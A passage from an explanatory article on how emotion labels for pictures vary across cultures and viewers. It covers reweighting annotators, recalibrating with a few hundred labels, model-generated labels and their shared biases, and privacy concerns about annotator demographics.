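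A simpler way to model individuals is to describe the viewer to a multimodal model. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 480 AI-generated pictures, each rated by 50 to 70 people from an international group. Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted each person's rating, with or without information about the rater's age, gender, country and emotional state at the time. The extra information had only small and inconsistent effects. Either the models don't know how such characteristics affect people's reactions, or the characteristics are weak predictors of any one person's reactions. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in both cases adding "a 40-year-old woman from Egypt" to the instructions is unlikely to help much.

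### Reweighting annotators to match the users

Reweighting, which Ding and colleagues used to test models, can also be a remedy. Survey researchers use it when a sample contains too few young people, for example. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied it to training data. Each annotator's weight depends on their group:

weight = group's share of the target population ÷ group's share of the annotators

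In this invented example, nine people label a picture, six from group A and three from group B. One person from A and two from B choose sadness, and the rest choose contentment.

| Intended users | Weight of each A vote | Weight of each B vote | Share for sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Half A, half B | 0.75 | 1.5 | 42% |
| 20% A, 80% B | 0.3 | 2.4 | 57% |

With the last set of weights, the majority label changes to sadness. Reweighting uses B's actual votes on each picture, so unlike recalibration, it can capture differences over individual ones. But the result depends heavily on three people. If one of B's two sadness votes had gone to contentment, the share for sadness would have fallen from 57% to 30%. By a standard survey formula, the nine weighted votes are about as informative as 4.5 equally weighted votes.

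Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators. Half of the annotator population was more likely than average to call a tweet offensive and half was less likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The balanced set had six annotators of each type per tweet. The unbalanced set had only three of the more sensitive type, and the corrected set duplicated those three votes to restore the balance. The researchers then trained a language model on each set.

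The models trained on unbalanced votes gave probabilities that were further from the real share of people who found a tweet offensive, and this error grew with the difference between the two types. Copying the missing votes removed nearly all of the extra error. F1 scores, which depend only on the final yes or no, hardly differed, so a developer who checks only F1 or accuracy could miss the problem and would see little benefit from the remedy. Ding and colleagues' census weights likewise hardly changed the accuracy of their models.

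For hate speech, which annotators reported in only 16.7% of cases, copying votes did not reliably help, except on tweets that people disagreed about. Rare emotions such as anger could have the same problem. The simulation also favoured the method, because the two types differed by a constant amount and the researchers knew everyone's type. In practice, weighting by age does not help if annotators disagree along religious lines.

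### Recalibrating on a few hundred labels

If a developer can't hire new annotators for the whole collection, they can still correct a response tendency with a small sample of labels from the intended users. Suppose a model predicts that an average of 30% of viewers will choose sadness for a new set of pictures. The developer asks 300 people from the target population to label one picture each, and 45% choose sadness. The developer then multiplies the model's odds of sadness on every picture by the number that raises its average prediction to 45%. Here that number would be at least 1.9, the ratio of the odds at 45% to the odds at 30%.

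A share of 45% measured from 300 labels has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is clearly not noise. With 50 labels the standard error would be 7 points, and the gap could be due to chance. Even 300 labels are too few for rare emotions. If 4% of the labels are anger, that is only 12 labels, and the true share could easily be 2% or 6%.

With 300 labels, the developer can also test whether recalibration is enough, using 200 to find the multipliers and the other 100 to compare the model's predictions with people's labels before and after. If agreement barely improves, the groups probably differ over particular pictures, and the developer needs more labels from the target population.

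Rescaling produced most of the improvement in Cowen and colleagues' American model on Japanese faces, but Chen and colleagues needed labels for particular kinds of picture to raise the Arabic scores in ArtECulture.

### Labels that models produce

Hiring people from every target population is expensive, and some teams now use multimodal models to produce the labels. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) labeled 17,716 EmoSet pictures this way in *Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs*. Nine freely available models, including Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, wrote free-form descriptions of the emotions each picture evokes. GPT-4 removed words that do not name emotions and sorted the rest into the psychologist W. Gerrod Parrott's hierarchy of six main emotions and 113 specific ones. A psychology postgraduate corrected the sorting in about 15 hours.

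Each of the models' words then counted as a vote for one of Parrott's 25 middle-level categories, and the categories with the most votes received the most labels. The pictures received an average of 4.9 labels each, drawn from 751 different words. This solves some of the problems of choosing a single label from a short list, because a picture can be both "peaceful" and "melancholy".

The team used the labels to write 462,369 statements about the pictures, some deliberately false. Five graduate students checked 3,164 of them, and 3,086 of those went into a test of multimodal models. Some of the statements describe how a particular kind of viewer would react. Models did comparatively badly on these, and Wu and colleagues found that targeted training was less likely to fix this weakness than errors on sentiment. However, the nine labelling models had supplied the imagined viewers, so these statements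 reflect the models' predictions about such people. The students could reject implausible statements, but the team did not ask viewers of the kinds described.

Voting across models removes errors that only one or two of them make. If each of nine models matched a population's label 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would match it about 90% of the time, but if all nine made the same errors, the figure would stay at 70%. Shared errors are likely when models learn from similar material. Nearly all the models tested on ArtECulture did worst on the Arabic labels, and Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with a bias towards English and Western culture. A vote among those models would probably keep that bias and make it look like a consensus.

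Showing models one another's answers did not reliably help either. For MultiEmo-Bench, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each review all three models' answers, without knowing which model gave which, and then give a final answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 51.05% to 46.97% and Gemini's from 43.62% to 41.46%. Claude's rose from 35.10% to 38.27%, still below the other two models' original scores.

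The best argument for model labels is that people sometimes prefer them. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024), 59 people compared GPT-4's emotion labels with human ones on 990 short texts where the two differed, and generally preferred GPT-4's. All 59 were native speakers of American English living in the United States. Their preference is evidence that GPT-4's labels suit Americans, but a similar test in Cairo might come out differently. Niu and colleagues also propose using GPT-4 to flag poor human labels. This would catch careless labels, but it could also flag careful ones from annotators whose culture the model represents badly.

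Models can also refuse the pictures that people disagree about most. In tests by Nowicki and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 58 of 692 IAPS pictures and GPT-4.1 refused 34, because of the companies' content rules. The IAPS includes nudes, which Chinese and American women rated very differently. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, refused none.

### Stereotypes, privacy and unknown users

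The main objection to group models is that they treat individuals as typical of their group. Even if most Chinese raters find a picture sad, a particular Chinese user may not, and may resent the assumption. The weak effect of personal details in Nowicki and colleagues' test supports this objection. Group predictions are easier to defend when the question is about a group, such as how people in a country will receive an advertisement. For one person's photo album, that person's own corrections are better evidence than their nationality.

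Reweighting and group models also require annotators to disclose personal details, some of which can be sensitive, such as politics or ethnicity. Eckman and colleagues warn that releasing these details, or even the weights based on them, may breach confidentiality, and that annotators sometimes give false information. Publishing vote totals for each group instead of individual records reduces the confidentiality risk, but not for an annotator who is the only member of a group. Recalibration requires less personal information, since the developer needs to know only that the new raters belong to the intended population.

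An operator may not know who that population is, and a wrong guess can be worse than no weighting. In the example with nine annotators, weights for a population that is 80% B put sadness at 57%. If the real users were 80% A, the best estimate from the same votes would be 27%, much closer to the unweighted 33%. The operator can instead ask a random sample of users to label some pictures, which gives the right mix without anyone's personal details, provided that those who answer resemble those who don't. Otherwise the operator can show the range of likely reactions and let the user choose a single label.
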